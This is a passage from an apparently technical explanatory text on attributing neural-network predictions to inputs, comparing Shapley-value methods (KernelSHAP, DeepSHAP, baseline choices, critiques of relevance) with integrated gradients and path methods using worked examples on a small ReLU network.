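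Ali and colleagues used conservative propagation to look for bias in DistilBERT, a language model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They explained the difference between its positive and negative outputs and collected the relevance of people's names. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but common Western male names such as "Lee" and "Barry" pushed the prediction most strongly towards positive. The names with the most negative influence included "Chan" and those of male political figures.

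More recent work applies attributions to the behaviour of larger systems. *Playing the Network Backward* cites Kahardipraja and colleagues (2025), who identified attention heads that retrieve information from the prompt and others that draw on knowledge stored in the weights. It also cites Komorowski and colleagues (2026), who used attributions during text generation to steer a model towards its instructions or the available evidence. Outside language, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies an efficient version of AttnLRP to a forecasting model and averages the size of each input's relevance over many samples.

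The evidence for the game formulation is narrower. *Playing the Network Backward* tests it only on image classifiers and leaves open whether the results carry over to language models or other kinds of data.

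## Computing Shapley values for the same prediction

Shapley-value methods use only a model's outputs, so they need no special rules for attention or normalisation. They work the same way for a transformer, a decision tree or a model available only through an online service.

### The game on inputs

Let n be the number of inputs and v(S) the worth of a coalition S, which is the output with all other inputs at their baseline values. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the example network needs four runs:

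| Inputs present | Values | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | (2, 0) | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| x2 | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 6 |

If x1 joins first, it raises the output from 0 to 12, and x2 then lowers it to 6. If x2 joins first, the output stays at 0, and x1 then raises it to 6. The Shapley value of x1 is the average of 12 and 6, which is 9. For x2 it is the average of −6 and 0, which is −3. The two values add up to 6.

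With n players there are n! orders, but a player's contribution depends only on who has already joined. Grouping the orders by that coalition gives the usual formula:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!]·(v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain player i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, since those members can arrive in |S|! orders and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. As Acharya and de Raaij point out, these weights make every coalition size equally likely. Giving each coalition the same weight instead would put almost all the weight on coalitions with about half the players.

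### Four axioms and one solution

The formula also follows from a list of requirements, which is how Shapley justified it in 1953. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, states them as four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the payoffs add up to the worth of the coalition of all players.
- **Symmetry:** two players who contribute the same to every coalition receive the same payoff.
- **Dummy:** a player who contributes nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
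- **Additivity:** if we add two games together, each player's payoff is the sum of that player's payoffs in the two games.

The axioms apply to games in which the empty coalition is worth 0. If the baseline output is not 0, we first subtract it from every coalition's worth, and efficiency then becomes completeness.

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. According to *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, the original theorem covered only superadditive games, in which separate coalitions never lose by merging. The example is not superadditive, since x1 alone is worth 12 and both inputs together are worth 6. Serrano gives the theorem without this restriction.

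The proof uses simple games in which a coalition is worth c if it contains every member of a fixed group T, and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are dummies and receive nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them an equal share of c. Every game is a sum of these simple games in exactly one way, so additivity determines the payoffs in every game. The example is the sum of two simple games. In the first, any coalition containing x1 is worth 12, so x1 receives 12. In the second, the coalition of both inputs is worth −6 and all others are worth 0, so each input receives −3. The totals are 9 for x1 and −3 for the other input.

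Additivity is the hardest axiom to defend as fair. Serrano calls it a mathematical property that keeps the solution simple to compute. But in 1985 H. Peyton Young derived the Shapley value without it. He replaced additivity and the dummy axiom with the requirement that a player's payoff depend only on that player's own marginal contributions.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought a version of this theorem to machine learning under the name SHAP. They consider explanations that approximate the model by a constant plus one number for each input present. This class includes layer-wise relevance propagation and LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. They impose three properties. The numbers must add up to the output, an absent input must receive nothing, and an input's number must not fall if the model changes so that the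 input contributes at least as much as before to every coalition. Lundberg and Lee conclude that only the Shapley value has all three.

That list also needs the symmetry axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave a counterexample in which the inputs always join in the same fixed order and each receives its marginal contribution. In the example network, this rule gives 12 and −6 if x1 joins first, or 6 and 0 if x2 joins first. Symmetry excludes this rule, which has all three listed properties even though its explanation depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

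Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people share the intuition behind the axioms. They told 52 participants about three men whose group earned $1 for each point of their best individual quiz score. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, so the group earned $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because the first two men are equally responsible for the first $4. Participants' answers agreed with the Shapley values much more closely than with the values from LIME or DeepLIFT, a method that passes changes from a reference input back through a network. This supports the axioms as a standard of fairness between people, but it is weaker evidence that they suit pixels or words.

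### A different baseline reverses a sign

With (0, 4) as the baseline, the output is 0 when neither input is present, when only x1 is present, at (2, 4), and when only x2 is present, at (0, 2). The output is 6 when both are present. Each input therefore contributes 6 if it is added second and 0 if it is added first, so the Shapley values are (3, 3) instead of (9, −3).

The Shapley value of x2 has changed sign, although the network and the input are the same. When x1 is 2, the output falls steadily from 12 to 0 as x2 rises from 0 to 4, so setting x2 to 2 gives a lower output than setting it to 0 but a higher output than setting it to 4. The sign of a Shapley value thus describes the effect of the actual value relative to the baseline, and x2 can have a Shapley value of +3 even though raising x2 would lower the output.

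The Shapley value of x1 also changes, from 9 to 3. While x2 is at 4, raising x1 from 0 to 2 has no effect, so x1 contributes only when it joins the coalition after x2.

### Three ways to be absent

The uniqueness theorem applies once every coalition has a worth. Calculating those worths from a model requires choosing how to treat the absent inputs, and the theorem doesn't determine that choice. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the many possible choices make the uniqueness result meaningless for model explanation. They compare three main versions.

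A fixed baseline makes the comparison explicit. When a bank has refused a loan, for example, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline with the applicant's own age. Age then receives no attribution, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. But someone has to choose the baseline, and often no choice is compelling. A fixed baseline can also create unrealistic inputs, such as photographs in which some pixels are black.

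Marginal sampling fills in the absent inputs from random rows of a dataset and averages the outputs, so it does not rely on a single baseline. But it ignores correlations, so it may combine an adult's height with an infant's weight. A model's output for such a patient may be arbitrary, because nothing similar appeared in training.

Conditional sampling uses only rows that match the inputs still present, so it produces only combinations that occur in the data. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values this way, but to compute them they usually assume the inputs are independent, which turns conditional sampling into marginal sampling.

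Suppose the dataset for the example network has three rows, (0, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2). The same prediction then has at least four sets of Shapley values:

| Treatment of absent inputs | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| Fixed baseline (0, 4) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Marginal sampling | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Conditional sampling | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The values in each of the last two rows add up to 4, the difference between the output of 6 and the dataset's average output of 2. The marginal values are also the average of the fixed-baseline values taken with each of the three data points as the baseline, including (2, 2) itself, which contributes (0, 0).

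The conditional values would be equal for any network, because the only row with x1 = 2 is also the only row with x2 = 2. Either input alone identifies that row and brings the expected output to 6, so whichever input joins first gets all the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that this happens whenever each value of the explained input is unique in the data, which is common for continuous measurements.

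Conditional sampling can even credit an input that the model does not use. In one of their examples, the model outputs y² and ignores x. Nearly all rows have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, and a rare row has x = 5 and y = 5. For the rare row, x and y each receive 11.25, because we know y is 5 once we know x is 5. The game still satisfies the dummy axiom, since x changes the expected output, but the axiom does not guarantee zero credit for an input the model ignores.

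Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in practice. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten measurements. Conditional sampling gave the other seven nonzero Shapley values, while a fixed baseline gave them zero. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would have made all ten Shapley values identical. Treating nearby measurements as matches reduces this sensitivity, but the results then depend on how close they must be to match.

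For a fixed baseline, Sundararajan and Najmi prove a uniqueness theorem about the model itself, which adds two requirements to the usual ones. First, changing an input's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change its attribution. Second, if the output never falls as an input rises, raising that input must not lower its attribution.

The choice therefore depends on the purpose. A fixed baseline or marginal sampling is suitable for finding out which inputs a model uses, for instance to check that it ignores a protected characteristic. Conditional values describe what each input reveals about the likely output, including through what it reveals about other inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi show that marginal and conditional sampling give the same values if the inputs are statistically independent.

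### Sampling and weighted regression

An exact calculation needs the worth of all 2ⁿ coalitions, which takes 4 runs of the network for two inputs and about a billion for 30. A small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, too many for an exact calculation by this method.

The simplest approximation averages marginal contributions over randomly chosen orders. In the example with baseline (0, 0), x1 contributes 12 or 6 with equal probability, so an average over 100 random orders typically misses the true value of 9 by about 0.3. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

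KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the values together by regression. It looks for numbers φ₀, φ₁, …, φₙ such that φ₀ plus the values of a coalition's members comes as close as possible to the coalition's worth. The squared error for a coalition of size s has the weight:

(n − 1) / (C(n, s)·s·(n − s))

Here C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the regression has to match their values exactly. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights the solution is the Shapley value.

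In the example, the two exact matches require φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 6. Each one-input coalition has weight ½, so the regression minimises ½·(12 − φ₁)² + ½·(0 − φ₂)². The solution is φ₁ = 9 and φ₂ = −3, which misses the worth of each one-input coalition by 3.

The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions, which show most clearly the effect of one input alone or of removing it from the rest. With ten inputs, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five about 0.0014. Using every coalition would still take 2ⁿ runs, so KernelSHAP uses a sample. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 inputs and one that used 3 of 100. KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than sampling orders did to reach similar accuracy.

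Approximation errors can still change the ranking of inputs. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the output of the public SHAP software with exact Shapley values for 3,200 predictions by small classifiers with yes-or-no inputs. The software ranked all the inputs correctly for only 3.5% of the predictions. For 70%, it put at most eight pairs in the wrong order. Getting the complete ranking right is a strict test, because a tiny error can swap two nearly equal values, but users often read only the ranking.

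For images, the players are commonly superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels, instead of single pixels. One way to remove a superpixel, used in LIME, is to replace it with the average of its surroundings. Fifty superpixels still form about 10¹⁵ coalitions, so sampling remains necessary, but the regression has 50 unknown values instead of 50,176. However, every pixel in a patch receives the same score, and the explanation also depends on how the software divides the image.

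### Approximations that look inside the network

Some methods run faster but need access to more than the network's outputs. DeepSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, calculates Shapley values for each small component of a network and combines them with a chain rule, as backpropagation does for gradients. It replaces each slope with a multiplier, the component's Shapley value for an input divided by that input's change from the baseline.

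For the example with baseline (0, 0), the weighted input of h1 rises from 0 to 4 and so does its output, so the multiplier of its ReLU is 1. The weighted input of h2 rises from −2 to 2 but its output only from 0 to 2, which gives a multiplier of ½. At f the multiplier is 1. Combining these with the weights gives:

- x1: 2·(3·1·2 + 1·½·(−1)) = 11
- x2: 2·((−1)·1·2 + 1·½·(−1)) = −5

The total of 6 is correct, but the exact values are 9 and −3. DeepSHAP treats each gate as a straight line between its baseline and its actual state. It never runs the network with only one input present, so its values don't reflect that h2 stays at 0 when either input is present alone.

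The result also depends on how we divide the network into components. If each neuron's weighted sum and ReLU form a single component, the values become 8.25 and −2.25. Sundararajan and Najmi make the same objection using the product x1·x2·x3, where all three inputs change from 0 to 1. Multiplying x1 by x2 first gives the inputs values of ¼, ¼ and ½, while multiplying x2 by x3 first gives ½, ¼ and ¼. Each input's Shapley value for the whole function is ⅓.

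Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) handles all coalitions of the same size together. It approximates the input that each neuron receives from a random coalition of that size by a normal distribution, and passes the mean and variance through the layers. The difference between the mean output with and without a given input estimates that input's average contribution at that size. The number of passes grows with the square of the number of inputs instead of exponentially, but the accuracy depends on how well normal distributions describe what the neurons receive.

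### Why exact values are hard for neural networks

No fast algorithm can calculate exact Shapley values for every ReLU network unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The argument uses the fact that a ReLU network can evaluate logical formulas, whose variables are either true (1) or false (0). ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and 1 − a computes "not a".

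We can add one more input, y, and let the network output 1 if the formula is true and y is 1, and 0 otherwise. If every input is 1 and every baseline value is 0, each coalition of the other inputs corresponds to one assignment of true or false to the variables. When y joins a coalition, it contributes 1 if that assignment makes the formula true and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value of y is therefore positive exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Finding out whether one exists is the satisfiability problem, and a fast general algorithm for it would imply P = NP.

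Approximations can still be useful. If only one assignment among billions works, the Shapley value of y may be so close to zero that a sampling estimate is zero, which is accurate enough for most purposes. Some simpler models also allow fast exact calculation. Huang and Marques-Silva cite an algorithm for a class of logical circuits that includes binary decision trees. Lundberg and Lee note that for a linear model with independent inputs, each value is the coefficient times the input's difference from its average.

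### Neurons as players

The players can also be units inside the network. Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, compute Shapley values for such units by switching off combinations of them. In the example at (2, 2), we can make h1 and h2 the players and set an absent neuron to 0. The output is then 8 with h1 alone, 0 with h2 alone and 6 with both. The Shapley values are 7 for h1 and −1 for h2.

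Following the routes gave these neurons 8 and −2. The difference comes from the last ReLU. When h2 is present without h1, the weighted input of f is −2 but the output is 0, so adding h2 before h1 does not lower the output. This version needs access to the network's interior. It also has its own baseline problem, because setting a neuron to 0 may put the network in an unusual state if that neuron is always active in normal use.

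### Can an irrelevant input receive credit?

Huang and Marques-Silva object to the exact Shapley values as well as to the approximations. They start by defining a logical explanation as a set of inputs whose actual values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. The set is irreducible if every input in it is needed for the guarantee. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible set, and irrelevant otherwise.

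Suppose a classifier has three yes-or-no inputs, and its output equals x2 if x1 is 1 and x3 if x1 is 0. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0. The only irreducible set of inputs that guarantees this output when fixed is {x1, x2}, so x3 is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is still 1/8 when absent inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1. At (1, 1, 1), x1 is relevant but has a Shapley value of 0, because fixing it raises the expected output when only x2 is already fixed and lowers it by the same amount when only x3 is.

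Shapley values can also rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe a decision tree with four inputs in which the only irrelevant input has a Shapley value of 0.1719 and the three relevant ones have −0.1198 each. They checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 62% of these functions, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one prediction, and in 1.9% an irrelevant input came first. The shares of individual predictions are about 10% and 0.2%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with such misrankings exist for every larger number of inputs.

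The irrelevant input in the decision tree has the opposite sign from the others, so one could argue that a careful reader would not confuse them. Marques-Silva and Huang answer that this input plays no role in changing the prediction either. Also, in about 12% of the functions, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one of the same sign.

A better defence is that the two approaches measure different things. In the three-input classifier, x3 is irrelevant once we know that x1 is 1. Before we know x1, learning that x3 is 1 raises the expected output from ½ to ¾. The Shapley value is an average that includes orders in which x3 comes before x1, so it counts this effect, and the dummy axiom does not apply. The example shows that an input can have a nonzero Shapley value without being necessary or sufficient for a decision, but not that the value miscalculates the input's average contribution.

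Most users, though, want to know about the actual prediction, and the objection is serious for them. A fixed baseline does not remove it. With (0, 0, 0) as the baseline, the irrelevant x3 receives ½ and the relevant x2 receives 0, because x2 already equals its baseline value.

Changing the worth of coalitions does remove it. Suppose a coalition is worth 1 if its inputs guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. An irrelevant input never turns an insufficient coalition into a sufficient one, so it is a dummy and receives 0. A relevant input does so at least once and never makes a sufficient coalition insufficient, so its value is positive. In the three-input classifier, x1 and x2 receive ½ each. The fault therefore comes from using average outputs as the worth of coalitions, not from the Shapley formula.

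The corrected version has two drawbacks. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-complete for the logical circuits that have a fast algorithm for ordinary Shapley values. Computing any score that is zero exactly for irrelevant inputs would show whether an input is relevant, so no fast algorithm for such a score exists unless P = NP. The corrected version also ignores the size of an output, so it suits a classifier's decision but not dividing up the 6 in the example network.

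### The two games side by side

| | Game on inputs | Stopping Game and Routing Game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | the inputs, or groups of them | Max and Min |
| Role of an input | joins coalitions | ends the game when play reaches it |
| Payoffs | outputs for different coalitions | biases and input values, or logarithms of contributions |
| Access needed | outputs only | weights and neuron outputs |
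| Baseline | required | not required |
| Cost | 2ⁿ runs, or a large sample | about one forward and one backward pass |
| Values at (2, 2) | (9, −3) or (3, 3), depending on the baseline | (5, −3) for the gradient, (18, −18) for αβ-LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 |

The difference in baselines is less clear than it looks in the table. Lundberg and Lee describe layer-wise relevance propagation as equivalent to DeepLIFT with the reference output of every neuron set to zero. On that reading, the method has a baseline that the user never sees and cannot change, and it may not correspond to any possible input. In the example, no input makes both h1 and h2 zero while keeping their gates open.

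The backward games use only the gate pattern at (2, 2), where all three gates are open. The game on inputs also runs the network at (2, 0) and (0, 2), where h2 gives 0. The output of 12 for x1 alone comes from the run at (2, 0), so this game's explanation of the prediction at (2, 2) depends partly on how the network behaves at other inputs.

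## Using integrated gradients to connect the two kinds of game

Integrated gradients also depends on how the network behaves at other inputs, namely the points between a baseline and the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). All inputs move together along a straight line from their baseline values to their actual values. The method averages the gradient along this line and multiplies the average by each input's change. With baseline x′ and input x, the attribution of input i is:

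IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt

Here t is the fraction of the line already covered.

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to fix a weakness of plain gradients. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. In the Stopping Game, the gate is closed at x = 2 and play never reaches x. Along the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages ½, and integrated gradients gives x a credit of 2·½ = 1, the full change in output.

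In the example network with baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points (2t, 2t). The gate of h1 is open all the way, but the weighted input of h2 is 4t − 2, so its gate opens halfway:

| Part of the line | Gradient | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (1, 1) | (6, −2) | rises from 0 to 4 |
| (1, 1) to (2, 2) | (5, −3) | rises from 4 to 6 |

The average gradient is (5.5, −2.5), and both inputs change by 2, so the attributions are (11, −5). Multiplying the gradient at (2, 2) by the input gave (10, −6) and left 2 for the bias of h2. Integrated gradients has no separate entry for biases, so it divides that 2 between the inputs. Each gets 1 because both contribute equally to opening the gate of h2.

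With baseline (0, 4), x1 rises to 2 while x2 falls to 2. The output stays at 0 until t = 0.625, when 2·h1 overtakes h2. The gradient is (5, −3) for the remaining 37.5% of the line, so the attributions are 2·0.375·5 = 3.75 for x1 and (−2)·0.375·(−3) = 2.25 for x2. As with the Shapley value, the sign of x2's attribution depends on the baseline.

### Why the attributions add up

Both pairs of attributions sum to 6, the change in the output. To prove completeness in general, let g(t) = f(x′ + t·(x − x′)) be the output at fraction t of the line. By the chain rule, its slope is:

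g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the attributions, which therefore equals f(x) − f(x′). In a ReLU network the slope of g jumps wherever a gate switches, but g is continuous and consists of finitely many straight pieces. The theorem applies to each piece, and the changes over the pieces sum to g(1) − g(0).

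The proof assumes that the gradient exists almost everywhere on the line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give max(x1, x2) as an exception. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the boundary between the function's two linear regions, where the partial derivatives don't exist. A rule for ties would define the attributions, but they would depend on how we write the function. If players stop at ties, all the credit goes to x2 when we write the function as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, and to x1 when we write it as ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1.

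Small changes in the input near such a boundary can also greatly change the attributions. At (1, 1.01), x2 receives everything, while at (1.01, 1), x1 does. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that the attributions of a ReLU network can be hypersensitive to the input in this way. If the gradient changes at a bounded rate, as in a Softplus network, the attributions do too. Averaging still removes many of the jumps in plain gradients. At (1.5, 0.5), where the gradient of the example network jumps from (6, −2) to (5, −3), integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives (9, −1) on both sides, because the gate of h2 opens only at the very end of the line.

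### Inputs as infinitely many small players

Integrated gradients has an older counterpart in cooperative game theory. In *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974), Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with so many players that no single one matters by itself. Economists use the result to share costs. If f is the cost of a project and the inputs are the quantities that different customers demand, each tiny unit of demand is a player, and each customer pays for all of their own units.

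Suppose we divide the change in each input of the example network into 1,000 equal steps and treat the 2,000 steps as players that join in random order. When 30% of the players have joined, they include roughly 30% of each input's steps, so the inputs are close to (0.6, 0.6), which is on the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 2). The next step changes the output by about its size times the gradient there. Each step is equally likely to join at any position in the order, so its expected contribution is an average over the whole line. The sum of these expected contributions for one input approaches its integrated gradient as the steps become infinitely small.

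*OperatorSHAP* (2026) uses this kind of limit for networks whose input is a function sampled on a grid. As the grid becomes finer, the ordinary Shapley values converge to the Aumann–Shapley value, which justifies training one explainer at several resolutions.

With only one step per input, the players are whole inputs and the result is the ordinary Shapley value. How far integrated gradients differs from the Shapley value depends on the function. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare them on products of powers, with inputs measured from the baseline. If both inputs equal 2, the product x1¹⁰⁰·x2 is 2¹⁰¹. The Shapley value gives half to each input, because removing either one reduces the product to zero. Integrated gradients divides it in proportion to the powers, giving 100/101 to x1 and 1/101 to x2. Both methods divide a product equally when each input appears in it only once, as in x1·x2, so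 they agree on any sum of such products. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) uses integrated gradients to approximate Shapley values, because computing them exactly takes exponentially more work as the number of inputs grows.

The gates of a ReLU network can also make integrated gradients and the Shapley value differ. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The smaller input, x1, determines the output all along the straight line from baseline to input, so integrated gradients gives it the full attribution of 1. The Shapley value gives each input ½, since neither raises the output without the other. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

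### Path methods and the uniqueness claim

The straight line is one of many routes from the baseline to the input. A path method follows any chosen curve γ(t) and credits each input with the gradient times its movement along the curve:

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t))·γᵢ′(t) dt

The proof of completeness works for every such path. Path methods are also linear, assign zero to inputs that the function doesn't use, and depend only on the function, not on how a network implements it. Sundararajan and colleagues stated that only path methods have all four properties, and that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs alike, but both statements turned out to need correction.

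"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" bases its claim about path methods on a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman on sharing costs. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks. It assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share, but a network's output can fall as an input rises, and attributions can be negative.

The difference allows methods that Friedman's theorem excludes, such as methods whose paths double back. For the product x1·x2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the path could go once around the unit square, through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The only nonzero credit x1 receives is −1, when it falls from 1 to 0 while x2 is 1. The input x2 receives 1 each of the two times it rises, for a total of 2. These attributions sum to the correct total of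 1, and the method has all four properties, but x1 receives a negative attribution even though raising it never lowers the product.

Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such cases with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as inputs move from their baseline values towards their actual values, no attribution may be negative. For smooth functions, they prove that a method satisfies this axiom, completeness, linearity and the dummy property if and only if it averages attributions over monotone paths, on which no input moves backwards. They extend the result to ReLU networks, provided the paths do not run along gate boundaries.

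The symmetry claim failed for another reason. Symmetry constrains the path only when two inputs have equal baselines and equal values. Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021 that a path can follow the straight line in those cases and bend in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add the requirement that an input's units must not affect its attribution. We can then rescale every input to run from 0 to 1, which gives all inputs the same baseline and the same value, so symmetry forces the path to be straight.

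Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove characterisations that don't assume a single path:

| Methods considered | Requirements that only integrated gradients meets |
|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | symmetry, independence of units |
| All methods with a baseline | completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, independence of units, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity |
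| Methods for analytic functions, which have convergent Taylor series | division of products according to powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

Under symmetric monotonicity, an input whose effect per unit is at least as large as another's at every point must receive at least as much credit per unit of change, even if the two inputs are in different models. Continuity under Taylor approximation means that as polynomial approximations of a function improve, their attributions must approach those of the function itself. ReLU networks are not analytic, but replacing each ReLU with an increasingly sharp Softplus gives attributions that converge to those of the original network, as long as the line doesn't run along a gate boundary.

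Proportionality requires that when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, each input receives credit in proportion to its size. Suppose two investors contribute 1 and 3 to a project that returns whatever exceeds a total of 3. The return is 1. Integrated gradients gives them ¼ and ¾, while the Shapley value gives each ½ because neither contribution earns anything alone. If every unit of money is the same, ¼ and ¾ seems fair. If each investor can only take part fully or not at all, equal shares are easier to defend. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that proportionality looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining a model, and they doubt that a single best method exists.

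### Occupation measures along a path

The Shapley value is also an average over paths. Each order in which the inputs can join gives a path that changes one input at a time from its baseline value to its actual value. Only one input changes on each leg, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus its attribution is the whole change in the output over that leg, which is its marginal contribution. Averaging these contributions over all n! orders gives the Shapley value for a fixed baseline.

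This makes it possible to connect the coalition game to the Stopping Game. By the gradient theorem, each partial derivative is the occupation measure of the input's Max state minus that of its Min state. Let Γₜ be the occupation measures of the game played at the point γ(t). Substituting them into the formula for a path method gives:

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (Γₜ(xᵢ+) − Γₜ(xᵢ−))·γᵢ′(t) dt

This formula follows from the published theorems on gradients and paths. On the straight line, γᵢ′(t) is the constant xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so integrated gradients averages the difference between the two measures over all the games along the line, then multiplies by the input's change. The Shapley value averages the same difference over the games along the n! paths that change one input at a time. For a fixed baseline, we can therefore calculate the Shapley values of one game from the occupation measures of the other, although *Playing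 the Network Backward* treats the two games as separate.

In the example with baseline (0, 0), Min stops at h2− during the first half of the straight line and continues during the second. The average measures are 6 and 0.5 for x1, and 0 and 2.5 for x2. Multiplying them by the change of 2 gives the first row below. The other rows follow the paths of the Shapley value:

| Path | x1: Max − Min | x2: Max − Min |
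|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 12 − 1 = 11 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| x1 first, then x2 | 12 − 0 = 12 | 0 − 6 = −6 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 7.2 − 1.2 = 6 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average of the two orders | 9.6 − 0.6 = 9 | 0 − 3 = −3 |

The last row agrees with the Shapley values computed from the outputs of the four coalitions. In the third row, x2 receives nothing because the gates of h1 and h2 are both closed while x2 alone rises from 0 to 2. When x1 then rises, the output stays at 0 for the first 40% of the leg and then grows at a rate of 5, so x1 receives 2·0.6·5 = 6.

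Calculating Shapley values this way would be wasteful, since a marginal contribution depends only on the outputs at the two ends of a leg. The paths also give the split between Max and Min, but calculating it requires the network's weights.

With marginal sampling, we can average the formula over many baselines. This doesn't work with conditional sampling, where a coalition's worth is an average over matching data rather than the network's output at one point, so there is no path to integrate along. The formula also doesn't extend to the Routing Game, because differences between that game's occupation measures give αβ-LRP relevance rather than derivatives, and integrating them along a path would not generally recover the change in the output.

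### Networks without biases

If a ReLU network has no biases and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients equals the gradient times the input. Multiplying all inputs by a positive number t multiplies every weighted input in the network by t, which doesn't change its sign. Every gate therefore stays in the same state along the line from zero to x. Max and Min keep the same policies and the gradient is constant, so its average is the gradient at x.

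If we remove the bias of −2 from h2 in the example network, h2 becomes ReLU(x1 + x2) and the output at (2, 2) is 4. The gradient is (5, −3) along the whole line, so integrated gradients gives attributions of (10, −6). The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same result. The Shapley values are (7, −3), because the path that changes x2 first still passes through a region where the gate of h1 is closed. Removing the biases makes integrated gradients agree with the backward methods, but not with the Shapley value.

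### Steps, baselines and the completeness gap

Software replaces the integral with an average over m points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually bring this average within 5% of the integral, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. The Shapley value takes more computation. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, following just one order of joining takes 10,000 runs of the network.

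They recommend checking whether the attributions add up to the change in the output, and using more steps if they don't. With baseline (0, 4) in the example and m equally spaced points ending at the input:

| Points | x1 | x2 | Sum | Gap from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 2.28 | 6.08 | 0.08 |
| exact | 3.75 | 2.25 | 6 | 0 |

With one integration point, the method is the gradient at the input times the change from the baseline. A small gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output suggests that the approximation is accurate but doesn't prove it, because errors at different gates can cancel. A small gap also doesn't show that the baseline or path was well chosen, because every path method is complete for every baseline.

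Sundararajan and colleagues look for a baseline input that has an output near zero and no signal of its own. They use a black image for object recognition and a zero vector in place of each word for text. The second condition matters because if the baseline were an image of a microscope with tiny adversarial changes, its score for "elephant" might be zero, but the attributions would partly describe the microscope.

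Another problem with a black baseline is that black pixels always receive zero credit, because an input that equals its baseline value changes by zero. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the black feathers of a blackbird therefore get none. A common remedy is to average the results over a black and a white baseline, or over many training images. The attributions then add up to the output minus the average output of the baselines. Averaging over (0, 0) and (0, 4) in the example gives (7.375, −1.375), but this hides that the two baselines give x2 credit of opposite signs. Other remedies change the path, for instance by gradually removing blur from the image. Sarpong and Commey include such choices in a checklist of what a study should report alongside its attributions.

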